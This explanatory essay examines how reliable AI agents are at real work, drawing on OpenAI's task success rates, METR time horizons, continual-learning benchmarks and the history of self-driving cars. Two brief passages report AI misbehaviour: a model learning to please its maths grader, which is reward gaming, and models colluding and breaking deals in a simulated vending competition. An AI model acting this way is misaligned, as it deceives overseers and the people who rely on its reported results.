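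### What the agents do well and badly

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's breakdown includes launching and monitoring training runs, in which a model learns from data, and writing code for inference, or running a finished model for users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the success rates for two more jobs. It also reports OpenAI's caution that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved.

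| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and for serving models | 25% |

For broader categories of work between August and October, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person a long time to correct.

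Agents can still save time when they fail more often than they succeed. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, the agent has a 46% chance of completing it, and checking the result takes 20 minutes. If the researcher redoes every failed task from scratch, delegating saves about an hour per task on average. If the chance of success is 25% and checking takes an hour, delegating loses an average of 15 minutes. OpenAI's researchers already value agents that nobody could leave unsupervised. When the company asked what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

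### How OpenAI counts a success

OpenAI explained its method in an earlier report, in September. An AI agent classified each session as a success or a failure, and OpenAI measured difficulty by the estimated time a person would need. It left out sessions with uncertain outcomes and chart points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It updated the method in November, so the figures in the two reports aren't directly comparable. The September success rates included tasks in which a person had helped. Over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

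Leaving out uncertain cases can make agents look better than they are. If 100 tasks end in 40 clear successes, 40 clear failures and 20 uncertain results, the reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. The uncertain results probably include a lot of messy work, since it is often hard to tell whether such work succeeded. An AI judge may also overrate a plausible summary or analysis, whereas code that crashes has clearly failed. That could partly explain why communication scored higher than infrastructure.

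The time estimates are another source of error, because nobody at OpenAI redoes the tasks by hand to time them. If a ten-hour job is mistaken for a three-hour one, an agent's failure on it lowers the success rate for three-hour tasks instead of ten-hour tasks.

OpenAI's caution about the choice of tasks matters even more when comparing March with October. Suppose an agent completes 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If 30% of its tasks are easy, it completes 25% overall. If staff learn what it is good at and 70% of its tasks become easy, its success rate rises to 45% although the agent hasn't changed. A change in tasks can also hide an improvement. A better agent that completes 80% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones would still score 45% if 70% of its tasks were hard.

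OpenAI's September report contains evidence that researchers were giving agents longer and more high-level tasks, which would hide some of the agents' improvement. Researchers were also using agents much more to monitor training runs and give technical help, which would make the improvement look larger because these two jobs had the highest success rates in November. Sorting tasks by length removes part of this problem, but it still treats a three-hour monitoring job and a three-hour coding job as equally difficult.

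Some signs of improvement don't depend on the classifier. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knew of no other channel run by people where those requests had gone instead. Staff evidently trust agents with a good deal of troubleshooting. The choice of easier tasks may explain some of the rise from 23% to 46%, but probably not all of it.

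### Naam's 16 minutes

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam draws a much less encouraging conclusion from the same data. A firm that wants dependable work needs a success rate far above 46%, so he estimates how short a task has to be for agents to complete it 80% of the time. He gets about 16 minutes for OpenAI's researchers, and about nine minutes from a similar chart that Google DeepMind published when it released Gemini 4 Argon. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show whether the company's agents are improving.

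Naam compares these lengths with the 80% horizons he derives from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google. Those are 33 and 41 times his figures for the two companies. The original AI 2027 scenario was more than 100 times too high. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either the scenario or METR's trend would predict.

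Part of the gap may come from how task length is measured, since METR times people who are new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates assume an expert who knows the project and works ten times faster than a newcomer, the remaining gap is about threefold for OpenAI and fourfold for Google. With a doubling time of four months, performance on real work would be seven or eight months behind the benchmark. If the expert's advantage is smaller, the lag is longer.

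Some of the tasks that researchers give AI agents may also be impossible, because the request is too vague, the idea behind it doesn't work, or a tool is broken. METR tries to remove faulty tasks from its set, but nobody screens researchers' everyday requests in this way. Naam has already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such cases, and says that uncertainty about the adjustment doesn't change his conclusions much. The unadjusted figure is also useful to employers, because a dependable worker notices when a request makes no sense and asks about it.

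### Fast growth at 50%, slow growth at 80%

Naam's claim of a widening gap seems to conflict with success rates that at least doubled in seven months. METR's formula, which relates success to task length, can help show whether the two are consistent. If OpenAI's two groups of tasks are assigned lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric mean of each range's endpoints, the formula gives one curve for March and another for October.

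| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

By a rough calculation, the length of real work task that agents complete half the time (the 50% horizon) has grown almost as fast as on METR's tests, while the length they complete 80% of the time (the 80% horizon) has hardly grown. The 50% horizon was four times the 80% horizon in March and eight times in October. This ratio has also risen on METR's tests.

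The 80% row is much less certain, because agents succeeded at far fewer than 80% of the tasks in both groups. If agents had completed 12% of the longer tasks in March instead of 13%, the March horizon would be about 17 minutes and there would be no growth. If they had completed 14%, the horizon would be nine minutes and the doubling time about eight months. Naam had month-by-month data, but he too is measuring a few months of change at a company that was also changing how it used its agents.

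A few months of slow growth in the 80% horizon may also be temporary. On METR's tests, the 80% horizon barely grew for most of 2025, then rose sharply within months. The same could happen with real work if the next models fix a common cause of failure.

Agents may be dependable at some tasks longer than 16 minutes, because the 80% horizon is an average over very different kinds of work. They already succeed nearly 80% of the time at monitoring a training run, but fail three times out of four on inference code. Naam's figure applies to a manager who hands over tasks without knowing which kinds suit the agent.

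Newsroom America notes that people disagree about how to interpret the gap between OpenAI's real tasks and METR's. Naam acknowledges the important reply that exponential growth soon makes up for a low starting point, since even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. He also acknowledges that AI 2027 predicted that benchmark times would differ from real ones. His strongest point is therefore about the rate of growth, for which he has the least data.

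### From 16 minutes to a working month

The 80% horizon has to double about 9.3 times to grow from 16 minutes to a working month of 167 hours. The table starts from October 2026 and uses the same doubling times as the extrapolation from METR's tests, along with the 19-month doubling time from the rough calculation for OpenAI's tasks. The last column adds seven doublings to go from 80% to 99% success, based on the October curve.

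| Doubling time | 80% success on month-long tasks | 99% success on month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.1 years (late 2029) | 5.4 years (early 2032) |
| 7 months | 5.4 years (early 2032) | 9.5 years (spring 2036) |
| 12 months | 9.3 years (early 2036) | 16 years (early 2043) |
| 19 months | 15 years (2041) | 26 years (2052) |

If we start instead from Google's nine minutes, the 80% dates come three to ten months later at the three shorter doubling times. With a four-month doubling time, using OpenAI's real tasks instead of METR's benchmark moves the first date from April 2028 to late 2029, which is still well within the fast view's ten years.

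The growth rate matters much more. If horizons on real work double every seven months or faster, Naam's figures are compatible with 99% success on month-long tasks within ten years. If the horizon for 80% success keeps growing as slowly as the rough calculation suggests, even 80% success on month-long tasks is 15 years away. The dates for 99% success are especially speculative because they extend a curve based on success rates of 35% and 46% into a range nobody has measured.

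### Tests without an answer key

Companies' records cover many tasks but give little detail about each. Controlled tests give more detail, and some recent ones help show what makes work hard for an agent.

MirrorCode, a test from METR and Epoch AI, is close to the ideal case for current training methods. The agent has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code or using the web, but it can run the original and check its own version by comparing their outputs on the same input. According to *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 completed one task in 14 hours for $251, while METR and Epoch AI thought a person would need two to 17 weeks. The agent had to plan the structure of a whole program, though it didn't have to decide what the program was for.

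METR's work on the NanoGPT speedrun gave a very different result. In this public contest, volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and 2026 they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps. METR gave six models a version from March 2026 that was already highly optimised and let each spend up to $10,000 per run.

METR wanted to find the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which spending on people and spending on an AI produce the same improvement. The AI is the better buy only below that budget. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* gives expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, and their apparent gains were noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains of about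 1% and 1.5%.

Agents could check automatically whether a change made training faster, but the timing didn't show them which ideas to try. They found the task hard because earlier contestants had already used the easy ideas. Human contestants also spent most of their time on ideas that failed. The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle be added to the project, but that many weren't very original.

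METR also stresses that its estimate of the human cost is very uncertain. In its post on the expenditure horizon, METR (2026) warns against generalising from the many reports of AI contributions to such contests, because people mostly report successes.

In November METR reported on tasks that no program can score. It asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. But performance had improved within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" for models such as Claude Opus 5.5. The findings are compatible if a design can meet a minimum standard without being useful to METR. Usefulness matters more to an employer, but the improvement is some evidence that training has helped this kind of judgement at least a little.

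In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had already used a similar set of rated conceptual arguments as one of five tasks it gave Opus 5.5 during ten working days of access before the model's release. Such tests compare a model's scores with human ratings, so developers could train a model to agree with the raters. That might teach the model to recognise good arguments, or only to imitate the raters' habits, much as Karpathy's example model learned what the program that marked its maths would reward.

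A few experiments come closer to a whole job. Wiblin describes simulated vending-machine businesses, an "AI Village" whose agents organise live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. The managers' problems are connected, so a late delivery may affect the staff rota, the menu and the day's takings. Wiblin calls these odd experiments our best attempts to measure the gap between clean and messy work. But one café can't provide an error rate. If the café loses money, the cause may be the AI or a bad location, and nobody can run the year again with a human manager.

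### Whether skill at checkable tasks carries over

Progress has sped up most clearly on work that developers can score automatically. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems in which models have no access to external tools, possibly because developers haven't focused their recent reinforcement learning on that setup. That would suggest the gains don't fully carry over even to technical work fairly close to what developers train on. But Epoch AI had only about a year of older results for this test, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

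In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR noted that the index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Researchers at Anthropic used the models mainly as assistants, not as replacements.

Still, whether work can be checked automatically only partly explains how well agents do it. OpenAI's agents were worst at inference code, which engineers can test for speed and correct output, and did much better at answering technical questions, many of which have no automatic test. Agents also contributed little to the NanoGPT speedrun, which has a precise score. Besides an automatic check, agents seem to benefit from a clear description of the finished result, a short distance between an action and its effect, and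 problems that resemble ones people have solved before. Much routine office work has some of these features even though no program can check it.

The evidence so far suggests that skill at checkable tasks partly carries over to real work, but that dependability carries over less than occasional success. OpenAI's agents became much better at real research tasks within seven months, and models improved at designing evaluations within a year. These gains would be hard to explain if training on checkable tasks taught nothing more general, unless developers also trained their models directly on similar work. People who hold the technical slow view can still make the narrower argument that agents will keep failing too often on messy work, even as they manage more of it. The slow growth at 80% success is some evidence for this, but it covers only a few months and one company.

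OpenAI's researchers are also unusual users. They understand the models well, and the median researcher's agents used $2,400 of computing a day in October at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Most of their work happens on computers that keep detailed records of what went wrong. An insurance office's tasks are generally simpler, but more of the information an agent would need is in phone calls, old letters and colleagues' memories.

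## Whether AI systems can learn on the job

Within six months, a new employee in an insurance office learns many things that aren't written down, such as which broker always sends incomplete forms, what their manager means by "urgent", and which mistakes of their own to watch for. Patel and Karpathy expected reliable AI work to be a long way off partly because agents couldn't learn on the job like this. In 2025 there was little direct evidence about how well agents learn from experience, but several groups have since tested it.

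### Why a deployed model does not remember

A language model holds its knowledge in its *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The developer normally stops adjusting them before release, and all customers then use the same weights. During a session, the model can still learn a new rule or fact from its *context*, the text it receives, which includes the request, any documents and the results of its own actions. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. When the session ends, the model loses the context, and its weights are unchanged.

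*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test built from connected work assignments, expresses the options in a formula. An agent consists of its weights θ and any information *s* that it keeps outside them, such as notes. After some experience *e*, an update rule *U* produces a new version of both:

(θ′, *s*′) = *U*(θ, *s*, *e*)

If the weights are frozen, θ′ equals θ, and everything the agent learns has to go into *s*.

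Developers can't simply keep training a model while it is in use, because new training may damage old skills. Researchers showed in 1989 that training a neural network on one task after another can overwrite what it learned earlier, because the tasks share the same weights. This problem, called *catastrophic forgetting*, is still a risk when developers retrain large models.

### Longer contexts, notes and retraining

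The simplest workaround is to keep everything in the context. The largest contexts now hold about a million tokens. An agent that reads and writes 200,000 tokens a day would fill one in a five-day week and about 25 in six months. Using more of the context doesn't always help. In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, which has models play a complicated board game repeatedly, GPT-5.5 scored 13 percentage points higher when the scaffold condensed its context at 250,000 tokens than when it did so at about 880,000. Claude Fable 5 scored 12 points lower with the lower limit.

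Condensing older material into a summary is called *compaction*. Like the summaries that frustrated Patel, it has to leave out details before anyone knows which ones will matter later. A person forgets details too, but often recalls one when a similar case comes up.

Agents can save notes in files from one session to the next, but they don't always write good ones. Generality Labs, an auditing firm Epoch AI hired to examine its board-game test, found that agents left contradictions in their notes and often filled them with irrelevant anecdotes. Even a well-kept file holds only what the agent can put into words. An experienced claims handler may sense that a letter will annoy a client without being able to state a rule for it.

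When the files grow too large to read in full, the scaffold can use *retrieval*, which means searching them and copying the most relevant cases into the context. Retrieval can cover years of records, but it depends on the search finding the right case and on somebody realising there is something to look up, whereas people learn from experience to notice problems they weren't looking for.

Periodic retraining does change the weights. A developer collects records of past work, selects the successful attempts and trains the next model on them, which can build skills that can't be written down in notes. But this happens months after the work was done, and the developer has to keep the model from losing older abilities. One office's habits are also of little use to the other customers who share the model, and the office may not let the developer see its files. The developer could train a separate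 copy for each customer, but models need many examples to learn what an employee remembers after hearing it once.

### Learning from a manual

Good notes help an agent only if it can learn from reading them. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability separately. Experts wrote 500 sets of material that was very unlikely to be in models' training data, such as the legal system of an invented country, and 1,899 tasks that require that material. Without the material, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With it, ten leading models from 2025 solved 17% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 24%.

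These scores look worse than they are because the marking was strict. Each task has about 17 requirements on average, and a model that misses any one of them fails the task. A model that met each requirement 92% of the time, independently of the others, would solve about a quarter of the tasks. But a single omission can matter a great deal at work. In one task, a user asked for an urgent drone delivery of hazardous goods and told the model to bypass the safety checks with a command that didn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused, then proposed an alternative that left out the legally required airspace request described in the manual.

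In more than half of the failed answers, the model ignored something relevant in the material, and in at least 60% it misapplied something. Many answers had both errors. Scores also fell as the input grew. Claude Opus 4.5's solve rate was over 20 percentage points lower when the input exceeded 120,000 tokens than when it was under 15,000, though the tasks with longer inputs may also have been harder.

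Clever ways of presenting the material have not helped much. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that twelve methods gave only limited gains over showing the model the whole text. It also found that 95.5% of the requirements examined could be traced to the task or the material, so missing information doesn't explain the failures. On Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, which uses sequences of related tasks, models that relied on plain in-context learning ranked first and second among 12 systems.

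### Games without instructions

Much of what people learn at work isn't in any manual. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of simple games without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. Scores depend on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so a player that finds the solution through long trial and error scores low.

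The best model scored 0.5% when the test appeared in March 2026, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026). Part of the problem was the scaffold. The standard version discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time, according to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026). It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score almost tripled without any change to its weights.

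| Model and games | Standard scaffold | With its maker's context management |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games (July) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |

OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. On the semi-private set, which ARC Prize doesn't publish, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the standard scaffold. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compared this figure with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different scaffold. With the same scaffold, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large gain within months.

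Astra's results depended heavily on memory. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% using OpenAI's context management, far above its best score without context management. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that Astra, with context management, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure for longer. The result is good evidence that AI doesn't always need far more experience than a person to learn something new.

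Learning is harder in an office than in these games. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, and each action has an immediate, visible effect. A clumsy email to a client may have no visible effect for weeks, and by then it is hard to tell which sentence caused the trouble. ARC Prize says the test doesn't represent the open-endedness of the real world. The test also doesn't measure whether a player still benefits from what it learned after a month of other work. Developers may also have trained their models on similar puzzles, which would raise scores without making the models better at learning in general.

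### Getting better with practice

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents improve when they replay the same game. The team wrote 20 text games with strange hidden rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and hard work doesn't. Agents played each game five or ten times, and the team compared their scores on the first few attempts and the last few.

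Claude Opus 5's score fell by 5 points across attempts when it kept nothing between them. It rose by 11 points when the model could read complete records of its earlier games, and by 21 points in a coding scaffold that let it decide when to review old feedback or run calculations. The comparison with the no-memory version shows that the later gains came from learning from experience rather than luck.

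Summaries sometimes hurt agents' performance. After one combination of ingredients failed in a gem-making game, the agent's memory software recorded a rule against many other combinations, including one that would have worked. Agents using Kimi K3 did better with raw records than with any method that condensed experience into lessons, but with Opus 5, some of those methods did better than raw records.

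The best student in each game reached an average peak score of 84, compared with 80 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 82 for Opus 5 in Claude Code. This comparison favours people because it sets the best of 21 to 30 students against an agent's average over three trials. The top five students in each game averaged 75. People varied their strategies more, while agents tended to settle for one that partly worked.

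Some agents also learned which actions worked but not why. When the characters or layout changed between attempts but the rules stayed the same, Claude Sonnet 5 improved less than half as fast as it did without those changes. Opus 5's improvement slowed only slightly. Employees often have to recognise an old problem in a new form, so this difference between the models is probably more relevant to work than their peak scores.

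Epoch AI's board game is a longer test. The part used in the test has 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours to play. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), published in July, found no improvement over 30 playthroughs. Epoch AI then began comparing each model's score on the last two of ten playthroughs with its score when limited to two. At first the extra practice made no difference or lowered the score. By October, in one version of the test, Opus 5.5 was completing five more objectives with practice, and other leading models two or three more.

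GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts, but Epoch AI found that it did so by using one overpowered card, which the best human tester had also used. Epoch AI banned the card because it wanted the test to measure broader learning than the discovery of a single trick. It had also tried giving models 18 playthroughs instead of ten, but stopped in September because the extra ones had little effect. So models now learn something from practice, but there is little sign yet that they keep learning with more of it.

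### Longer jobs

*Continual Learning Exam* comes closer to ordinary work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each consisting of five linked assignments. The agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. In one task, a team uses an old processor design. The agent works out which later bug fixes matter, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, prepares a security review and writes the warnings for customers, drawing on its earlier findings throughout.

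The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 48% of the assignments and completed all five in 23% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second try after each failure. These figures understate its ability, because assignments it never reached count as failures. It passed 86% of the first assignments and between 66% and 85% of the later ones it reached. Its pass rate didn't fall steadily from one assignment to the next, although the tasks in which it got furthest were probably the easier ones. The team didn't run the same agent with its memory wiped before each task, so it's unclear how much the experience it kept was helping.

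In *EdgeBench* (2026), ByteDance Seed, the research group of TikTok's parent company, let models work on each of 134 tasks for 12 hours with feedback. The average score followed a curve that levels off:

*S*(*t*) = *S*max / (1 + (*t*mid/*t*)^β)

Here *t* is the time in hours, *S*max is the ceiling and *t*mid is the time the model takes to reach half of it. For Claude Opus 4.8, the ceiling is 55%, *t*mid is 0.8 hours and β is 0.93. The formula gives 51% after 12 hours and 54% after 72. A thousand hours, roughly six months in a job, would add less than one percentage point to that. Twelve hours of data can't really support a forecast that long, and the gains also include the benefit of having more time to work. But if this pattern holds, a firm will gain more by waiting for the next model than by giving the present one more experience.

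Simulations can test how well agents run a business over longer periods. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), agents managed a simulated vending machine. The individual tasks, such as ordering stock and setting prices, were easy, but performance often deteriorated over time. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version that lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands. Andon Labs, which created both, estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000. When three models ran competing machines in August 2026, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Competition may have held profits down, and the human figure is only an estimate, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the agents missed opportunities a good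 manager would find.

A real kiosk did much worse in 2025. According to Futurism, an AI agent ran it in a newspaper's offices, with another agent as chief executive. The agent running the kiosk started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and lost its money. Models have improved a great deal since, at least in the simulation.

### Models that update themselves

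Some researchers want models to change their own weights as they work. In *test-time training*, the system trains the model on the material it is working with. For instance, it might hide part of a document, have the model predict the missing part, and adjust the weights to reduce the error. One 2026 method, TT-SI, looks for cases the model is unsure about, generates similar examples, and trains on them. Test-time training counts as learning on the job only if the system keeps the changes for later work, but many experiments concern a single problem or session.

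*Nested learning*, which Google researchers proposed in 2025, divides a model into parts that update at different speeds. The fast parts adapt to new text while the slow ones preserve older knowledge, which should reduce forgetting. Some of the *Learn2Play Bench* researchers took another approach, building a system that leaves the model's weights unchanged. It looks up past attempts, estimates which actions helped and makes the model more likely to choose them.

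The leading companies' products still rely mainly on memory outside the weights. OpenAI says it uses retained reasoning and compaction to run its models in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. *Continual Learning Exam* says Codex and Anthropic's Claude Cowork follow preset routines for memory and skills that give the agent some choice about what to keep. Better notes might count as the satisfactory solution that Sholto Douglas of Anthropic expected in 2026, but these products don't show a model that keeps retraining itself on each customer's work.

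Developers have practical reasons to be cautious about letting a model's weights change after release. The changed model would no longer be the one they tested, and customers could teach it bad habits, by accident or deliberately. Bad habits are hard to find in the weights and even harder to remove, whereas a supervisor can delete a bad note in seconds.

### Whether it takes a breakthrough

The claim that AI needs a breakthrough to learn on the job looks weaker than it did in 2025. In Epoch AI's board game, models went from no measurable learning to gains of two to five objectives within three months. In ARC-AGI-3, they went from almost nothing to near-perfect scores within six months. Their weights stayed fixed during play in both cases. Each new model was better at using its context and notes, so ordinary progress was already reducing the problem. AI also has an advantage over people, because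 a thousand copies of an agent can read a lesson within hours of one copy writing it down.

Frequent retraining can make up for some of the limits of notes, and companies now release new models every few months. If many customers' agents struggle with the same accounting software, a developer can train the next model to use it properly. But knowledge that matters to only one office has to stay in that office's files.

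The claim that AI systems need a breakthrough to learn on the job remains plausible only for learning over long periods and for knowledge that is hard to write down. The tests that show clear evidence of learning last for hours or a few dozen attempts, and most give quick feedback. Agents that stop improving after ten games may also stop improving after two weeks in a job.

For many jobs, context, notes and regular retraining will probably be enough. If an agent keeps mishandling one broker's forms, a supervisor can add a line to its instructions, and every copy will handle them correctly the next day. But the supervisor may not know what instruction to write if the agent keeps misjudging which clients need a phone call instead of a letter.

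## Rare failures and the precedent of self-driving cars

An agent can learn only from cases that come up, and some rarely do. An insurance office may handle thousands of ordinary claims a year but only one from a policyholder whom the government has wrongly recorded as dead. An agent that handles the ordinary claims perfectly may still mishandle that one, and the office can't test the agent on every rare case beforehand because nobody can list them all. Developers of self-driving cars have struggled with this problem for decades.

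### The march of nines

Each kind of unusual situation is rare, but there are many kinds. Suppose a system fails in every kind of situation at first, and its developers fix the kinds one at a time, starting with the most common. If the *k*th most common kind occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*², about six fixes reduce the failure rate to 10%. Reducing it to 1% takes about 60 fixes, and 0.1% takes about 600. The rarer kinds are also harder to find. If a situation occurs once in a million miles, a test fleet has to drive three million miles for a 95% chance of meeting it once.

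Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, calls this process a "march of nines". On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said a demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached only the first nine, and that each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes as much work as the last. He thought his team had got through two or three nines in five years, though he wasn't sure of the count.

Assuming that each nine takes the same amount of work is more optimistic than the example above, in which each takes about ten times as many fixes as the last. The assumption holds only if later improvements cover many kinds of situation at once, as when a better model handles something it wasn't trained on. At Karpathy's pace, each nine took 20 to 30 months. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, agents would gain a nine in about 13 months under the constant failure rate model.

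### From the first demonstrations to driverless taxis

Karpathy traces the history of self-driving cars back to 1986, when a Carnegie Mellon University truck drove itself on roads. Around 2014, a friend at Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, took him for a ride around Palo Alto. The car drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close.

Many companies also expected self-driving cars to arrive soon. *Hindsight 2021* (Pushing Pixels, 2021) quotes a September 2016 forecast by a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years. Lyft's competitor Uber sold its self-driving unit in December 2020, and Fortune (2024) lists Apple and General Motors' Cruise among the other companies whose self-driving efforts failed. Some people were sceptical. The investor Kai-Fu Lee promised to eat a million Tesla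 robotaxis if that many were on the road in 2020, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks offered to help him.

The journalist Timothy Lee had been sceptical for longer. In 2010 he bet against the author Ryan Avent, who believed his infant daughter would never need to learn to drive. According to The Dish's *Learning To Drive, RIP* (2010), Lee staked $500 that on the girl's sixteenth birthday, someone without a licence would not be able to get into a self-driving car in Washington, fall asleep and wake up in Philadelphia. He expected self-driving cars eventually, but doubted that consumers could get them before the 2030s. Lee won the bet when it came due in March 2026.

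He won on a journey between two cities, but within some cities people without a licence could already ride in a car with nobody at the wheel. Waymo (2025) publishes crash data for its driverless cars since September 2020. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Dmitri Dolgov*, an interview with the company's chief technology officer, describes an early public service with no safety driver. By May 2026 Waymo was providing 500,000 trips a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026).

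The wait between an impressive demonstration and a working service therefore depends on which demonstration one starts from.

| Demonstration | Years until driverless public service (2020) | Years until 500,000 trips a week (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon's truck (1986) | 34 | 40 |
| Google's first test cars (2009) | 11 | 17 |
| Karpathy's perfect ride (about 2014) | 6 | 12 |

Karpathy thinks coding agents began to work in December 2025. If they followed the shortest of these paths, people could leave them unsupervised in some settings by the end of 2031 and in many by the end of 2037. But self-driving cars are only one technology, and their starting date can move by almost three decades, so they are weak evidence for any particular year. They are better evidence that an impressive demonstration can come many years before a dependable product.

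Even 500,000 trips a week may not count as wide service. Karpathy's standard is that people no longer bother to get a driving licence, which is still a long way off. The programmer John Carmack has bet $10,000 that cars able to drive themselves in all conditions, apart from natural disasters and emergencies, will be on sale or for hire in major American cities by January 2030. Coding Horror's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet* explains that its author took the other side because he thinks everyone underestimates how difficult fully autonomous driving is.

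Waymo's growth also shows the risk of extrapolating from a trend. Its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling about every five months. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* noted that at this rate they could pass a million by early 2026. Instead, the next doubling took 13 months, and in November 2026 the company still put the total at "over half a million", according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Ride numbers depend on cars, permits and customers as well as software, so they are weak evidence of how fast the driving itself improved.

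### A safer driver that still needs help

Waymo's safety record is the best evidence that the march of nines can succeed. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 82% fewer causing any injury, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

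The 95% figure compares about three serious crashes with the roughly 58 expected from human drivers. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, which would still be a large improvement. Waymo does the analysis itself, using crash reports it must file with the federal government, and its human comparison figures leave out freeways. Quartz (2026) reports that the research has been peer reviewed, but that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The record therefore covers the conditions Waymo has chosen, but not many others in which people drive.

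Waymo's cars also get help from people. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analysed state data on 4.08 million rides from July to September. Remote staff helped a stopped car 161,824 times, or about four times per 100 rides. They helped as often per mile as in the previous quarter, even though collisions had fallen to 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters with comparable data. A year earlier, Karpathy had warned that driverless services had moved the person out of sight more than they had removed them.

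An office agent that asked for help with 4% of its tasks and almost never did damage would be very useful. But it would have to ask for help on the tasks it would otherwise fail, and in the Princeton tests most agents' confidence was a poor predictor of whether they had succeeded.

### Cones, floods and a power cut

Waymo's cars have had far more trouble with unusual situations than with ordinary traffic. The company began freeway rides in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. The following spring, its cars drove into freeway construction zones in Arizona and California. Waymo's recall report lists more than a dozen such cases, according to Potter (2026) in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo paused freeway rides in May, recalled almost 3,900 cars in June and returned to the freeways in late July with new software.

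On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into another construction zone, on US Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles responded by banning Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. It said the incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions.

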